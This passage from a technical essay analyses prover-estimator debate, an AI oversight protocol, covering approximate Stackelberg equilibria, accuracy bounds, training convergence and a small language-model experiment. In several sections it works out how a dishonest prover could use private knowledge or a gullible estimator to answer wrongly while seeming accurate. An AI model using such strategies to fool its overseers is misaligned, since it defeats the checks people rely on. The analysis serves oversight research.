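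A dishonest Alice claims the report is correct. If Bob gives each calculation a 90% chance of being correct, she picks the wrong one, says "too high" and gains 0.9. If he gives them all a low probability, she picks a correct one and says "too low". His best option is to give each one 50%, which still lets her gain 0.5, or 50 times the honest reward. So if Alice had this kind of private knowledge on 2% of questions, she could answer every question wrongly and still earn as much as the honest prover is guaranteed (own calculation).

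An argument whose flaw only Alice can find is therefore far more dangerous than an obfuscated one, and she needs less private knowledge as the honest reward gets smaller.

In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Gurkenglas objected that he couldn't find the assumption of equal knowledge stated anywhere. He suggested it might be possible to prove that, without this assumption, no protocol can tell honest provers from dishonest ones. Irving agreed that they hadn't stated it explicitly, because they had taken it for granted for years that Alice and Bob have similar heuristics and computing power. The paper makes the assumption by letting Bob's circuits call the strategies available to Alice.

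Irving thinks the guarantee breaks if Alice is a stronger model than Bob, or just a very different one. He wrote that any result of this type needs "some kind of 'B knows what A knows' invariant."

Starting with two copies of one model satisfies this condition only at first. Training then pushes the copies in opposite directions, since one gains what the other loses. Alice could learn things about her own arguments that Bob can't reproduce unless he keeps access to her current version (own reasoning). A developer who upgraded only the prover would break the condition immediately.

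## What an alpha-approximate equilibrium allows

No trained model plays an exact best response, so a guarantee that held only at exact equilibria would be of little use in debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore state their guarantee for approximate equilibria, in which each debater may fall short of its optimum by up to a small amount α (alpha).

### The two inequalities

L and F are again the payoffs of the leader and the follower. Let f(x) be the follower's response to x. The rule f is a complete plan, with one response for each strategy the leader could fix. In Definition 3.4 of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a leader strategy x* and a response plan f form an α-approximate Stackelberg equilibrium if

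1. F(x, f(x)) ≥ F(x, y) − α for every leader strategy x and every follower strategy y
2. L(x*, f(x*)) ≥ L(x, f(x)) − α for every leader strategy x

The first inequality means that whatever strategy the leader commits to, the follower's response earns at most α less than a best response would. The second means that the leader can't gain more than α by committing to a different strategy, given how the follower would actually respond to it.

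In a Nash equilibrium, Alice considers what she would earn by switching strategies while Bob's strategy stays fixed. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, Bob's response changes with her strategy, so she compares strategies by what she would earn given his actual response to each, even if he would respond badly to some of them.

With α = 0, this is the exact equilibrium, except that the follower can break ties however it likes. In the two-by-two game from earlier, unfavorable ties left the leader with no best commitment. A positive α removes the problem. If α is 0.01, playing Up 49% of the time is enough, because it earns 3.49, which is within 0.01 of the limit of 3.5.

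### Responses to strategies that nobody plays

The first inequality covers every leader strategy, although the leader plays only one. In the earlier game with two lies, Alice earns 2 by answering correctly, and Bob never encounters a lie. But she has a reason to be honest only because Bob would prepare for whichever lie she committed to.

Suppose Bob can handle only the first lie. As long as Alice is honest, their debates go exactly as before, so an observer wouldn't notice Bob's weakness. But Alice could now earn 3 by telling the second lie, so the second inequality fails for any α below 1.

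Outside zero-sum games, the follower could also use its unplayed responses as threats. In the market game, firm 2 threatened to make 4 units whatever firm 1 did. If the definition covered only firm 2's response to the quantity firm 1 actually chose, it would allow this threat when firm 1 gave in and made 4 units too. The first inequality rules the threat out for any α below 1, because carrying it out against 6 units would lower firm 2's profit by 1.

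Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, describes the same requirement by drawing the game as a tree. Each commitment has its own branch, and the follower needs a best response on every branch. Mixed strategies create infinitely many branches because each choice of probabilities is a separate commitment.

### The cost of slack in a zero-sum game

In a zero-sum game, approximation does little damage. Let V be the maximin value, the highest payoff that the leader can guarantee itself. Write α_L for the leader's slack and α_F for the follower's, both at most α. Then x* guarantees the leader at least V − 2α, whatever the follower does. The argument has three steps (own derivation; the proof of the accuracy theorem uses the same inequalities):

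1. Some leader strategy earns at least V against every response, including the one in the follower's plan. By the second inequality, the leader's payoff at the equilibrium is at least V − α_L.
2. The follower could improve on f(x*) by at most α_F. Since its gain is the leader's loss, switching to a best response would cost the leader at most α_F.
3. The worst-case payoff of x* is therefore at least V − α_L − α_F, which is at least V − 2α.

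The worst case can't be better than V, because V is the best worst case any strategy can achieve. So it lies within 2α of V, with each player contributing an error of up to α.

Both can be used up at once, as in this example with made-up payoffs for Alice, who leads:

| | Bob is careful | Bob is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Alice argues well | 1 | 1 |
| Alice argues sloppily | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Here V is 1. Suppose Alice argues sloppily and Bob is careless. Her payoff is 0.9, which is 0.1 less than she could get, and Bob loses 0.1 by being careless. This is an approximate equilibrium with α = 0.1, and her strategy's worst-case payoff is 0.8.

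Alice's slack can lower her payoff to no less than V − α_L. Bob's slack can raise it to no more than V + α_F, because Alice gains whatever Bob loses through his mistakes.

The proof uses the first inequality only for the strategy that Alice actually plays. Bob's responses to her other strategies affect the proof through the second inequality, which requires that none of those strategies would earn her much more. So in debate the definition is stricter than necessary for the guarantee (own reasoning). Bob's responses to the lies that Alice doesn't tell only have to be good enough to make those lies unprofitable, not almost perfect.

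### Games that are not zero-sum

Step 2 fails in other games because a change that barely lowers the follower's payoff can greatly lower the leader's. In the two-by-two game, Up gives (2, 1) against Left and (4, 0) against Right, and Down gives (1, 0) and (3, 1). If the leader commits to the half-half mixture, the follower is indifferent, and switching from Right to Left lowers the leader's payoff from 3.5 to 1.5. So a strategy from an exact equilibrium can have a worst case 2 below its equilibrium payoff, even when the follower must best-respond exactly.

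*Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) grants that an indifferent follower might reasonably do the leader a favor, but studies a leader who plans for the worst. The table shows how much protection such a leader gets in this game from playing Up less often (own calculation):

| How often the leader plays Up | What the follower loses by playing Left | Leader's payoff from Right | Leader's payoff from Left |
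|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 49% | 0.02 | 3.49 | 1.49 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 3.45 | 1.45 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 3.25 | 1.25 |
| 0% | 1 | 3 | 1 |

At 49%, the leader gives up 0.01 and is safe from a follower who would sacrifice less than 0.02. A follower willing to sacrifice more than that can still lower the leader's payoff by 2.

This happens in other games too. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, call a Stackelberg equilibrium unstable if the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. They prove that if both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 the leader has a single optimal commitment, which is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable. Roughly, if the follower strictly preferred one response to a mixed commitment, the leader could do better by adjusting the mixture slightly, and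 would keep adjusting it until the follower was indifferent between that response and another. In zero-sum games, by contrast, every Stackelberg equilibrium is stable.

The leader's achievable payoff is more robust than its strategy. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, showed that the possible leader payoffs form an interval, which shrinks to a single number in almost all games. In such a game, the leader can get as close as it likes to the optimal payoff by moving slightly away from the optimal mixture, no matter how the follower breaks ties. But Bulinski and colleagues warn that a leader who stays too close to an unstable commitment remains vulnerable to small mistakes by the follower.

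A small slack can cause the leader a much larger loss even when there are no ties to break. Suppose that in the market game firm 2 always makes 0.1 units more than its best response, which lowers its profit by only 0.01. Firm 1's best output is then 5.9 units, and its profit falls from 18 to about 17.4, a loss about 60 times as large as firm 2's. If firm 2 makes 0.01 units too many, it loses 0.0001 and firm 1 loses about 600 times that (own calculation). The follower's loss shrinks with the square of its error, while the leader's shrinks only in proportion to it. So no fixed multiple of α limits the leader's loss in this game, whereas in a zero-sum game the leader never loses more than 2α.

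### Committing against an imperfect follower

Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, work out how a leader should handle such followers. They assume that the follower may choose any response whose payoff falls short of its best by less than δ (delta), and that it picks the one worst for the leader. (This δ is unrelated to the one in the estimator's tests.) The leader commits to the strategy that does best under that assumption. The model doesn't specify why the follower errs. The follower may have misread the leader's strategy or failed to find the best response, or the leader may have been wrong about the follower's payoffs.

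How much the leader loses by being this cautious depends on what they call the inducibility gap. It is the largest number Δ such that, for each of the follower's options, the leader has a strategy that makes that option better for the follower than all others by at least Δ. In the two-by-two game, Δ is 1, because Up makes Left better by 1 and Down makes Right better by 1.

If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and δ is below Δ, the leader loses at most δ/Δ compared with the exact equilibrium. To prove this, Gan and colleagues construct a commitment:

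- Take the leader's strategy from the exact equilibrium, where the desired response is at least as good for the follower as any other.
- With probability δ/Δ, play instead the strategy that makes the desired response better than the others by Δ.
- The desired response is now better by at least δ, so the follower chooses it.
- The leader plays its original strategy the rest of the time, so it loses at most a share δ/Δ of its payoff.

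In the two-by-two game with δ = 0.1, this means the leader plays the half-half mixture with probability 90% and Down with probability 10%, so it plays Up 45% of the time, as in the table. The leader loses 0.05. The theorem allows a loss of up to 0.3 once the leader's payoffs are rescaled to fit the theorem's assumptions (own calculation).

The theorem assumes a finite number of options, so the market game doesn't contradict it. Firm 2 can choose any quantity, and nearly equal quantities earn it nearly equal profits, so there is no positive gap.

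When δ exceeds Δ, the leader's guaranteed payoff can drop suddenly. In the two-by-two game, it falls from 3 to 2 as soon as δ passes 1, because no commitment can then rule out Left. The leader then does best by playing Up (own calculation). Gan and colleagues give a game in which the exact equilibrium strategy and the maximin strategy each guarantee at least 0.25 less than the robust strategy, on the scale from 0 to 1.

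The robust commitment is also hard to find. Computers can find an exact Stackelberg equilibrium quickly, but Gan and colleagues prove that even approximating the robust one to within 1/(2n), where n is the number of follower options, is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method for large games, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. If the leader also has to estimate the payoffs from noisy samples, the number of samples needed for an error of ε grows as 1/ε² when δ is well below Δ. When δ is at least Δ, there are games in which no number of samples reliably brings the leader close to the robust payoff.

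Debate avoids these problems because it is zero-sum. In any game, the robust payoff lies between the leader's exact equilibrium payoff and its maximin value. In a zero-sum game these two are equal, so the leader loses nothing by protecting itself against an imperfect follower (own reasoning).

### What alpha doesn't measure

Even when α is small, the players' strategies can be far from those of an exact equilibrium. In matching pennies, always playing heads and always playing tails are both exact best responses to an opponent who flips a fair coin, though the two strategies never make the same choice. Outside zero-sum games, nearly identical strategies can also earn very different payoffs. In the two-by-two game, a leader who plays Up 49.9% of the time earns 3.499, and one who plays it 50.1% of the time earns 1.501, because the follower changes its response in between (own calculation).

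Nor does α count wrong answers. It is an amount of reward, and what it means depends on the honest reward G. Take α = 0.001 and the three arguments with 12 subclaims per split and a depth of 3 (own calculation):

| What the combining rule requires | G | α as a share of G |
|---|---|---|
| More than half hold, and all 12 do | 1/16 | 1.6% |
| More than half hold, and 8 of 12 do | 1/256 | 26% |
| All 12 subclaims hold | 1/20,736 | about 2,070% |

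In the last case, a prover could earn nothing and still be within α of the honest reward. Even when α is small compared with G, a prover may answer correctly and still fall short of the honest reward, for instance by picking the wrong subclaims to pursue. The accuracy theorem has to combine α with G and η to limit wrong answers.

Payoffs are averages over questions, so a small α can also allow rare failures. An estimator that loses 0.5 on one question in 500 and plays perfectly on the rest has a slack of only 0.001.

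The shortfall also depends on which strategies the definition counts as available. If an estimator is the best that a small network can represent, its shortfall is zero relative to other small networks, but it may still do far worse than the larger estimator that soundness guarantees. The accuracy theorem needs the shortfall to be small relative to all the estimators that the soundness proof allows (own reasoning).

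Finally, both inequalities compare a player's strategy with *every* available alternative, not just with similar ones. Suppose that a prover's policy has two parts, its answer and the argument it gives, and that its payoffs against Bob's best response are as follows (made-up numbers):

| | Argument for the wrong answer | Argument for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 0.01 | 0 |
| Correct answer | 0 | 0.06 |

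A prover that is wrong on every question earns 0.01. It earns less if it corrects some of its answers but keeps its arguments, or corrects some of its arguments but keeps its answers. A training method that tries changing only one of the two at a time will therefore leave the prover's strategy unchanged. But the prover could gain 0.05 by changing both together, so its strategy is not part of an α-approximate equilibrium for any α below 0.05.

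## From slack to bounds on reward and accuracy

Theorem 6.2 combines the two halves of Theorem 6.1 into a limit on how often the prover can be wrong at equilibrium. Let ε (epsilon) be an error level that the designer chooses, and let G = 1/ρ^(d+1) be the honest reward, as before. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that:

- Questions come from a fixed distribution, and each one splits recursively with width *q* and depth *d*.
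- A single strategy available to Alice meets the provability condition on all but a share εG of questions.
- Her argument is ρ-stable on all but a share εG of questions.
- Bob can use any estimator of the size that soundness requires for η = εG.
- The two strategies form an α-approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice leading, and α is below εG.

Alice then answers a fraction greater than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. This bound holds in every such equilibrium, so it doesn't matter which one training reaches.

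### The proof

Let R be Alice's average reward at the equilibrium and γ the share of questions she answers wrongly. The proof bounds R from above and below, then compares the two bounds.

1. By soundness, some estimator would hold Alice's strategy to (1 − γ)G + η.
2. Bob may be using a different estimator, but he could gain at most α_F by switching to that one. Since his loss is Alice's gain, R ≤ (1 − γ)G + η + α_F.
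3. By completeness, an honest prover earns at least G on every question that meets both conditions. Averaged over all questions, this comes to at least (1 − 2ε)G, however Bob responds.
4. Alice could gain at most α_L by switching to the honest strategy, so R ≥ (1 − 2ε)G − α_L.

The lower limit can't exceed the upper one:

(1 − 2ε)G − α_L ≤ (1 − γ)G + η + α_F

Moving γG to the left and everything else to the right, then dividing by G, gives

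γ ≤ 2ε + (η + α_L + α_F)/G

With η = εG and both slacks below εG, the right side is less than 2ε + ε + 2ε, or 5ε.

The June 2025 version of the theorem required α < ε/2*n*, where *n* is the length of the question, and guaranteed accuracy above 1 − 4ε. The honest reward in that version was about 1/*n*, so the allowed slack shrank as the question got longer instead of depending directly on ρ and *d*.

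### What a given slack costs

The bound divides by G because a wrong answer lowers Alice's reward by about G when Bob responds well. If the proof can't account for some amount of reward, wrong answers could therefore occur at a rate of about that amount divided by G.

Take ρ = 2 and *d* = 3 again, so G is 0.0625, and let ε be 0.02. Then η is 0.00125, and wrong answers on 1% of questions cost Alice only 0.000625. If both players have a slack of α, the formula gives the following (own calculation):

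| α | Share of questions Alice may get wrong | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 94% |
| 0.00125 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.005 | 22% | 78% |
| 0.01 | 38% | 62% |
| 0.01375 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.03 | 102% | none |

The 38% for α = 0.01 has four parts. Alice's slack accounts for 16%, because she can be wrong on 16% of questions and lose only 0.01. Bob's slack accounts for another 16%, because his mistakes can give her back 0.01. The questions that fail a condition add 4%, and the limits on Bob's computation add 2%.

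A coin flip between yes and no is right half the time, so the guarantee is worthless once α reaches about 0.014. That is small compared with the range of Alice's total reward in a debate, which is about 3.8. The 90% guarantee requires each player to be within 0.00125 of its optimum, or about one part in 3,000 of that range.

A larger estimator wouldn't help much. Halving η would raise the guaranteed accuracy by one percentage point and quadruple the size of Bob in the soundness proof. Reducing α from 0.01 to 0.005 would raise the guaranteed accuracy by 16 points, so the guarantee in this example depends mostly on how well the debaters play.

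### Questions that fail a condition

In step 3, the honest prover's average depends on how much she can lose on questions that aren't provable or don't have a stable argument, which together make up at most a fraction 2εG of all questions. If she gets at least G − 1 on each of them, they lower her average from G by at most 2εG, so it is at least (1 − 2ε)G.

But she could lose more than that. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the payoffs of a debate as lying between −1 and 1, but the rewards in their protocol can add up to a total outside that range. With ρ = 2 and *d* = 3, the weights of the three splits and the human check sum to 1.875. An honest Alice who is mistaken about everything could in principle lose 1.875 on a question where she would otherwise have earned 0.0625, which would put her 1.9375 below G.

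If we allow for this, her average could be as low as (1 − 3.875ε)G, and the guaranteed accuracy falls from 1 − 5ε to 1 − 6.875ε. With ε = 0.02, the guaranteed accuracy is 86.25% instead of 90% (own calculation).

The error bound is still proportional to ε. If ρ is at least 2, the weights, including the opening's, sum to less than 2, so the constant stays below 7. If ρ is close to 1, the weights hardly shrink from one round to the next, and the constant can rise to 2*d* + 7, or 13 for three splits.

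A more careful prover restores the 5 (own derivation). Suppose that, in each round, Alice checks two things before she says which way Bob is wrong:

- Do her own answers to the subclaims imply her answer to the current claim?
- Would the split be ρ-stable if those answers were right?

She can do this without knowing the true answers, and she can do it quickly because *q* is small. If either check fails, she says "about right" from that round on, so she can't lose anything more.

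As long as both checks pass, the cancellation in the completeness proof works with her answers in place of the true ones. If Bob gains by contradicting her in one round, he loses the same amount in the next. If she stops before he loses it, the amount is at most 1/ρ. If she reaches the human check and her answer there is wrong, she ends up at most 1 below G.

On questions that meet both conditions, the checks always pass and she plays as before. Her average is therefore at least (1 − 2ε)G, and the theorem's constant of 5 is correct if this strategy is available to her. Allowing only half as many exceptions would also be enough when ρ is at least 2.

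The larger practical problem is that the theorem allows so few exceptions. In the example, each condition may fail on only one question in 800. Alice can lose 16 times as much on a bad question as she gains on a good one, so even a few bad questions could make honesty unattractive.

Alice could fail on many more questions if she knew in advance which ones she couldn't argue well. She could answer those as best she can, say "about right" throughout, and lose at most G per question. Each condition could then fail on one question in 50 without changing the guarantee (own calculation). So the guarantee depends on whether the prover knows the limits of its own knowledge, as well as on how much it knows.

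### Fragile and deep arguments

The theorem allows a slack of εG, and G shrinks by a factor of ρ with every extra split. The share of exceptions shrinks at the same rate. For a guarantee of 90%, the requirements are as follows (own calculation):

| ρ | *d* | G | Largest slack | Exceptions allowed for each condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1/16 | 0.00125 | 1 in 800 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/128 | 0.00016 | 1 in 6,400 |
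| 2 | 10 | 1/2,048 | 0.00001 | 1 in 102,400 |
| 4 | 3 | 1/256 | 0.00008 | 1 in 12,800 |
| 4 | 6 | 1/16,384 | 0.000001 | 1 in 819,200 |
| 12 | 3 | 1/20,736 | 0.000001 | 1 in about a million |

Multiplying all the rewards by a constant doesn't help. If every reward in the first row were 16 times as large, an honest prover would earn 1, but the loss from each mistake by either player would also be 16 times as large.

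The table also shows a tradeoff in choosing ρ. Setting it at 2.25 excludes majority votes in which less than 90% of the evidence is on one side. Raising it to 4 admits arguments where only two thirds of the evidence agrees, so fewer questions fail the stability condition. But it also lowers the failure rate the theorem allows. With three splits, that rate falls from about 1 in 1,300 to 1 in 12,800, so the change helps only if it removes at least nine tenths of the failures.

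G also determines how many debates training needs to get a useful signal. When Alice goes from always wrong to always right, her average reward rises by roughly G. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that a useful signal takes roughly ρ^d debates, which fits a situation where most debates reveal nothing and roughly one in ρ^d exposes a flaw, lowering Alice's reward by about 1.

More debates are necessary if the rewards are noisy. In the factoring example with a single split, Alice's reward has a standard deviation of 0.3. If the rewards vary that much, the number of debates needed to estimate her average reward with a standard error of half of G is (own calculation):

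- about 92 if G is 1/16
- about 23,600 if G is 1/256
- about 155 million if G is 1/20,736

The number grows with the square of 1/G. A designer could remove some of the noise by giving Alice the average reward implied by Bob's probabilities instead of drawing an answer at random, but the human verdicts and the path of the debate would still vary.

Li and colleagues show that some human judgments are unavoidable, even for a checker that sees the whole argument, can talk to Alice without limit, and can ask the human judge about any piece of evidence. If every split has a fragility of at least ρ and no two pieces of evidence are the same, the checker needs at least (1 − 2*e*)ρ^*d* human judgments to settle a question with an error probability of *e*. For ρ = 4, *d* = 3 and a 1% chance of error, that is 63 judgments. If the checker asks for fewer, another possible set of human answers reverses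 the conclusion and differs only on pieces the checker is unlikely to ask about.

This lower limit applies to settling one question, whereas training averages over many. It still suggests that the factor ρ^d comes from the structure of the arguments and that better rules won't remove it, at least while the judge is a black box.

### Inferring accuracy from the reward

The upper limit on R is useful even without the rest of the proof. Since 1 − γ is Alice's accuracy, step 2 can be rearranged to

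accuracy ≥ (R − η − α_F)/G

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using the prover's average payoff in this way to check whether training has succeeded. In the running example, if Alice earns an average of 0.055 and Bob's slack is at most 0.00125, her accuracy is at least 0.0525/0.0625, or 84%.

The formula follows from soundness alone, so it doesn't require stable arguments, a prover who can answer every subclaim, or a prover near her optimum. If Alice earns 0.055, she can't be at the equilibrium of Theorem 6.2, where she would earn at least 0.05875. Either her play falls short of optimal by more than the theorem allows, or too many questions fail one of its conditions. The 84% guarantee holds in either case (own calculation).

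A low reward is a reason not to trust the prover, but it doesn't prove that the prover's answers are wrong. If Alice earned 0.02, the formula would guarantee only 28% accuracy, but she might still be right about everything. Her reward could be low because she supports correct answers with fragile arguments that Bob can exploit.

If Alice's reward is too high, it is a sign that Bob's slack is large. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so Alice can earn at most 0.065 if Bob's slack is at most 0.00125. If she earns 0.1, Bob's slack must be at least 0.03625, and the formula no longer guarantees anything useful (own calculation). Someone who watched only Alice's reward during training could mistake its rise for progress.

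A gullible estimator can also make a dishonest prover appear accurate without producing a suspiciously high reward. Suppose Alice answers every question wrongly, Bob always gives her answer a 90% chance of being right, and she says "about right" in every later round. She earns her entire reward in the opening, 0.9 × 0.0625 = 0.05625. If the developers assumed that Bob's slack was 0.00125, they would calculate an accuracy of at least 86%, although her true accuracy is zero.

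Bob's actual slack here is at least 0.055, because a suitable estimator could have held Alice's reward to 0.00125. With that figure, the formula correctly gives no guarantee (own calculation). Developers can observe R but not α_F, which compares Bob with every estimator available in the soundness proof. If they train a new estimator against the same prover and it lowers her reward by 0.02, the old one's slack was at least 0.02. If the new one does no better, training may still have missed a better one.

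A stronger prover makes this worse. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving requires that Bob know what Alice knows, which is in effect a condition for the formula to apply. If Bob doesn't, he may be unable to keep her reward low even with no slack.

### Averages and single questions

Even a reliable figure of 84% doesn't show which answers are right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove only that the payoffs reward correct answers on average. They acknowledge that they don't prove the judge can tell who is right on every question.

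The reward from a single debate can be misleading. In the factoring example with one split into ten claims, the honest reward is 0.01. A dishonest Alice who says "too low" earns ten times as much in nine debates out of ten, even though her average reward is zero.

Repeating the debate on the same question doesn't necessarily help. Suppose half of a large set of subclaims are true, neither debater can tell which, and Bob gives each one a probability of 50%. If Alice always says "too low", she gains 0.5 on the true ones and loses 0.5 on the false ones, so she gains nothing on average. But on a question where her argument leads to a true subclaim, she gains 0.5 every time the debate is repeated, even if her answer to the question is wrong (own example).

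The average also depends on the mix of questions used in training. A prover can have 90% accuracy overall and still get every question wrong in some category, as long as that category makes up no more than 10% of the total. To guarantee 90% accuracy within a category that makes up 5% of the questions, the overall error must be at most 0.5%. In the running example, ε then has to be 0.001, so the slack must be below about 0.00006, a twentieth of what was enough before (own calculation). If a rare type of question matters a lot, it would be easier to train on more questions of that type.

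Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote that they believed an average-case analysis was necessary. The later protocol by Li and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, covers the same class of problems without one. On every question, it catches a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d, provided Bob picks subclaims at random by the prescribed procedure. An honest Alice with a sufficiently stable argument always wins. Honest play is then each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, so the guarantee doesn't depend on who commits first.

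In one debate under these rules, a small slack can still allow many wrong answers. With ρ = 2 and *d* = 3, a wrong answer loses at least one time in eight. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, a slack of 0.01 on each side could allow wrong answers on 16% of questions.

But repetition works here, because Bob makes a new random choice each time and his chance of catching a wrong answer doesn't depend on the question. If the designer runs 35 debates on every question and Alice loses if Bob catches her even once, she loses more than 99% of the time when her answer is wrong. The same slack then allows wrong answers on only about 2% of questions (own calculation, leaving out questions without a stable argument).

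## Can training reach such an equilibrium?

The accuracy theorem applies to debaters who are already close to equilibrium. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that developers can reach equilibrium with "standard methods that converge to Stackelberg equilibria in zero-sum games". Such methods exist for small games and games with a convenient structure, but most known guarantees for games between neural networks are much weaker.

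### Updating the estimator more often

They advise updating Bob several times for each update of Alice. Training changes a model's weights in small steps, each in the direction that raises its reward fastest against the current opponent. If Bob hasn't caught up with Alice's latest strategy, her reward mostly reflects how well she exploits an outdated opponent. After several updates, Bob is closer to a best response, so Alice's next step depends on what her strategy earns against an estimator that has adapted to it, which is how a leader should compare strategies.

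A small game shows the difference. It comes, with the signs reversed, from Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*. Alice picks a number x, Bob picks a number y, and Alice's payoff is

x² − 5xy + y²

Bob's best response is y = 2.5x, which gives Alice a payoff of −5.25x², so as the leader she should pick x = 0. But if Bob stays at y = 0, her payoff is x², and she gains by moving away from 0. So (0, 0) is a Stackelberg equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium.

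In gradient descent-ascent, Alice follows the slope of her payoff upwards while Bob follows it downwards. If both use a step size of 0.1, they spiral away from (0, 0), and their distance from it grows by about 10% per step. If Alice's step size is 0.02 and Bob's stays at 0.1, they spiral inwards by about 6% per step (own calculation). Jin and colleagues point out that, when steps are small, giving the follower a larger step size is essentially the same as letting it take several steps for each of the leader's.

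Alice doesn't have to predict Bob's reaction in this game. Once Bob is at y = 2.5x, the slope of her payoff with y held fixed is 2x − 5y, or −10.5x. This is also the slope of −5.25x², her payoff when Bob always best-responds. The slopes match because, in a zero-sum game, a small change in Bob's strategy has almost no effect on either payoff when he is at his best response.

This shortcut doesn't work in the market game. If firm 2 always best-responds, but firm 1 adjusts its output as if firm 2's were fixed, firm 1 stops at 4 units instead of 6 (own calculation). *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019) addresses this by giving the leader an update that includes the follower's expected reaction. The leader's learning rate also shrinks relative to the follower's. When they trained image generators this way, the leader's update stopped the cycling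 that often occurs when both networks learn at the same time.

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) trains policies on human preferences with a follower that learns faster than the leader. In the simplest version of its game, a guarantee holds even when both players use the same step size, but it covers only the average of all the strategies played during training. A debate developer would normally use the final model, and averaging the weights of many networks doesn't give a network that plays their average strategy (own reasoning).

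### What the convergence theorems guarantee

If training does settle down, it might do so at what Jin and colleagues call a local minimax point. This is a pair of strategies where the follower can't improve by changing its strategy slightly, and the leader can't improve by changing its strategy slightly if the follower then makes a small change in reply.

As the follower's learning speed relative to the leader's grows without limit, the stable resting points of gradient descent-ascent are provably exactly the local minimax points, apart from some degenerate cases. If both players learn at the same speed, training can also settle at points that aren't equilibria of any useful kind.

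Training can't use an infinite speed ratio in practice, but Fiez and Ratliff (2020) show in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* that a finite one is enough. Each well-behaved local equilibrium has a threshold ratio. Above that threshold, training converges to the equilibrium if it starts close enough and takes small enough steps. In the game above, the threshold is 1 (own calculation). In general it depends on the payoff's curvature near the equilibrium, so a developer who chooses five estimator updates per prover update can't know in advance whether five is enough.

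Jin and colleagues also analyse a schedule closer to the one for debate. Before every leader step, the follower finds a response within a fixed amount of its best, which corresponds to the follower slack α_F. The leader then doesn't cycle. It ends up, on average, where its worst-case payoff is nearly flat, with a remaining slope of at most about

2√(ℓ × α_F)

where ℓ measures how quickly the slopes of the payoff can change. (The theorem uses a smoothed version of the worst-case payoff, and it has another term that shrinks as training continues.) To reduce the remaining slope by a factor of 10, the follower has to cut its slack by a factor of 100.

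This result assumes that the follower can get close to its global best response, which is a strong assumption for a neural network. It also guarantees only that the leader reaches a stationary point, where small changes to its strategy barely affect its payoff. That payoff may be far below what the leader's best strategy would achieve.

Training may not even be able to stop at the best strategy. In another of their examples, again with the signs reversed, Alice's payoff is cos(y) − 0.2xy, where y lies between −2π and 2π. Her best commitment is x = 0, to which Bob has two best responses, y = π and y = −π. Alice gains by lowering x if Bob plays π and by raising it if he plays −π. She therefore has a reason to move either way, although moving hurts her once Bob switches to the other response (own calculation).

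Even finding a resting point can be too hard. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2020) showed this for games in which one player's choice restricts the other's. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) extended the result to the more natural case where each player chooses freely within its own range. The problem is PPAD-hard, which means it is at least as hard as finding Nash equilibria in general games, and nobody knows a fast method for that.

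When a model learns alone, each sufficiently small step uphill increases its reward, so it keeps making progress until it reaches a flat spot. With two opposed players, no quantity improves at every step, so their strategies can cycle. But the hardness result concerns the worst case, and debate might be an easier game.

Global guarantees exist for games with more structure. In *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games*, Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2025) prove global convergence to a Nash equilibrium for a class of zero-sum games that unfold over several steps. Georgios Piliouras, who co-designed prover-estimator debate, is a co-author. Roughly, the proof relies on a condition that rules out flat spots far from a player's optimum, and nothing guarantees that this condition holds in a debate between language models.

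There is even less theory for games that aren't zero-sum, for instance because each debater has an extra reward. According to *Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2026), earlier results on learning in such games either were local or relied on strong assumptions, such as a follower who ignores the future. The paper adds error bounds for a method that estimates the value of each action in each situation.

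### Why the debate theorem needs more

The results of Jin, Fiez and their colleagues mostly compare a player's strategy with nearby strategies, while the debate theorem compares it with every available strategy, including an estimator that the proof gives no way to compute.

So even against an estimator that best-responds perfectly, training can leave the prover at a local equilibrium where it gets every question wrong.

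When only the prover is stuck, you can usually tell from its low reward. A stuck estimator is more dangerous, because it can make a dishonest prover look accurate. Extra estimator updates help only if they improve the estimator (own reasoning).

### An experiment with small language models

Guan and Hou tried this schedule on language models in what they describe as the first end-to-end test of prover-estimator debate. They took the questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Each debate started with the claim that a particular answer was correct.

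The prover and the estimator were separate copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion weights. The experiment used two larger models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, in place of a human judge. They checked the final subclaims several times and took a majority vote.

Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per question in each batch:

- The estimator learned after every iteration. Its training minimised the Brier score, the squared difference between its probability for a subclaim and the judge's verdict of 1 or 0.
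- The prover learned after every fifth iteration, so it had at most 20 updates (own calculation). It used a standard reinforcement learning method with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

The estimator hardly improved. Its Brier score kept fluctuating, though without some of the worst spikes seen in a run with no training, and its accuracy on subclaims stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was negative most of the time, with a few brief positive spikes. A measure of how far the prover had moved from the original model stayed almost flat, and Guan and Hou write that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same.

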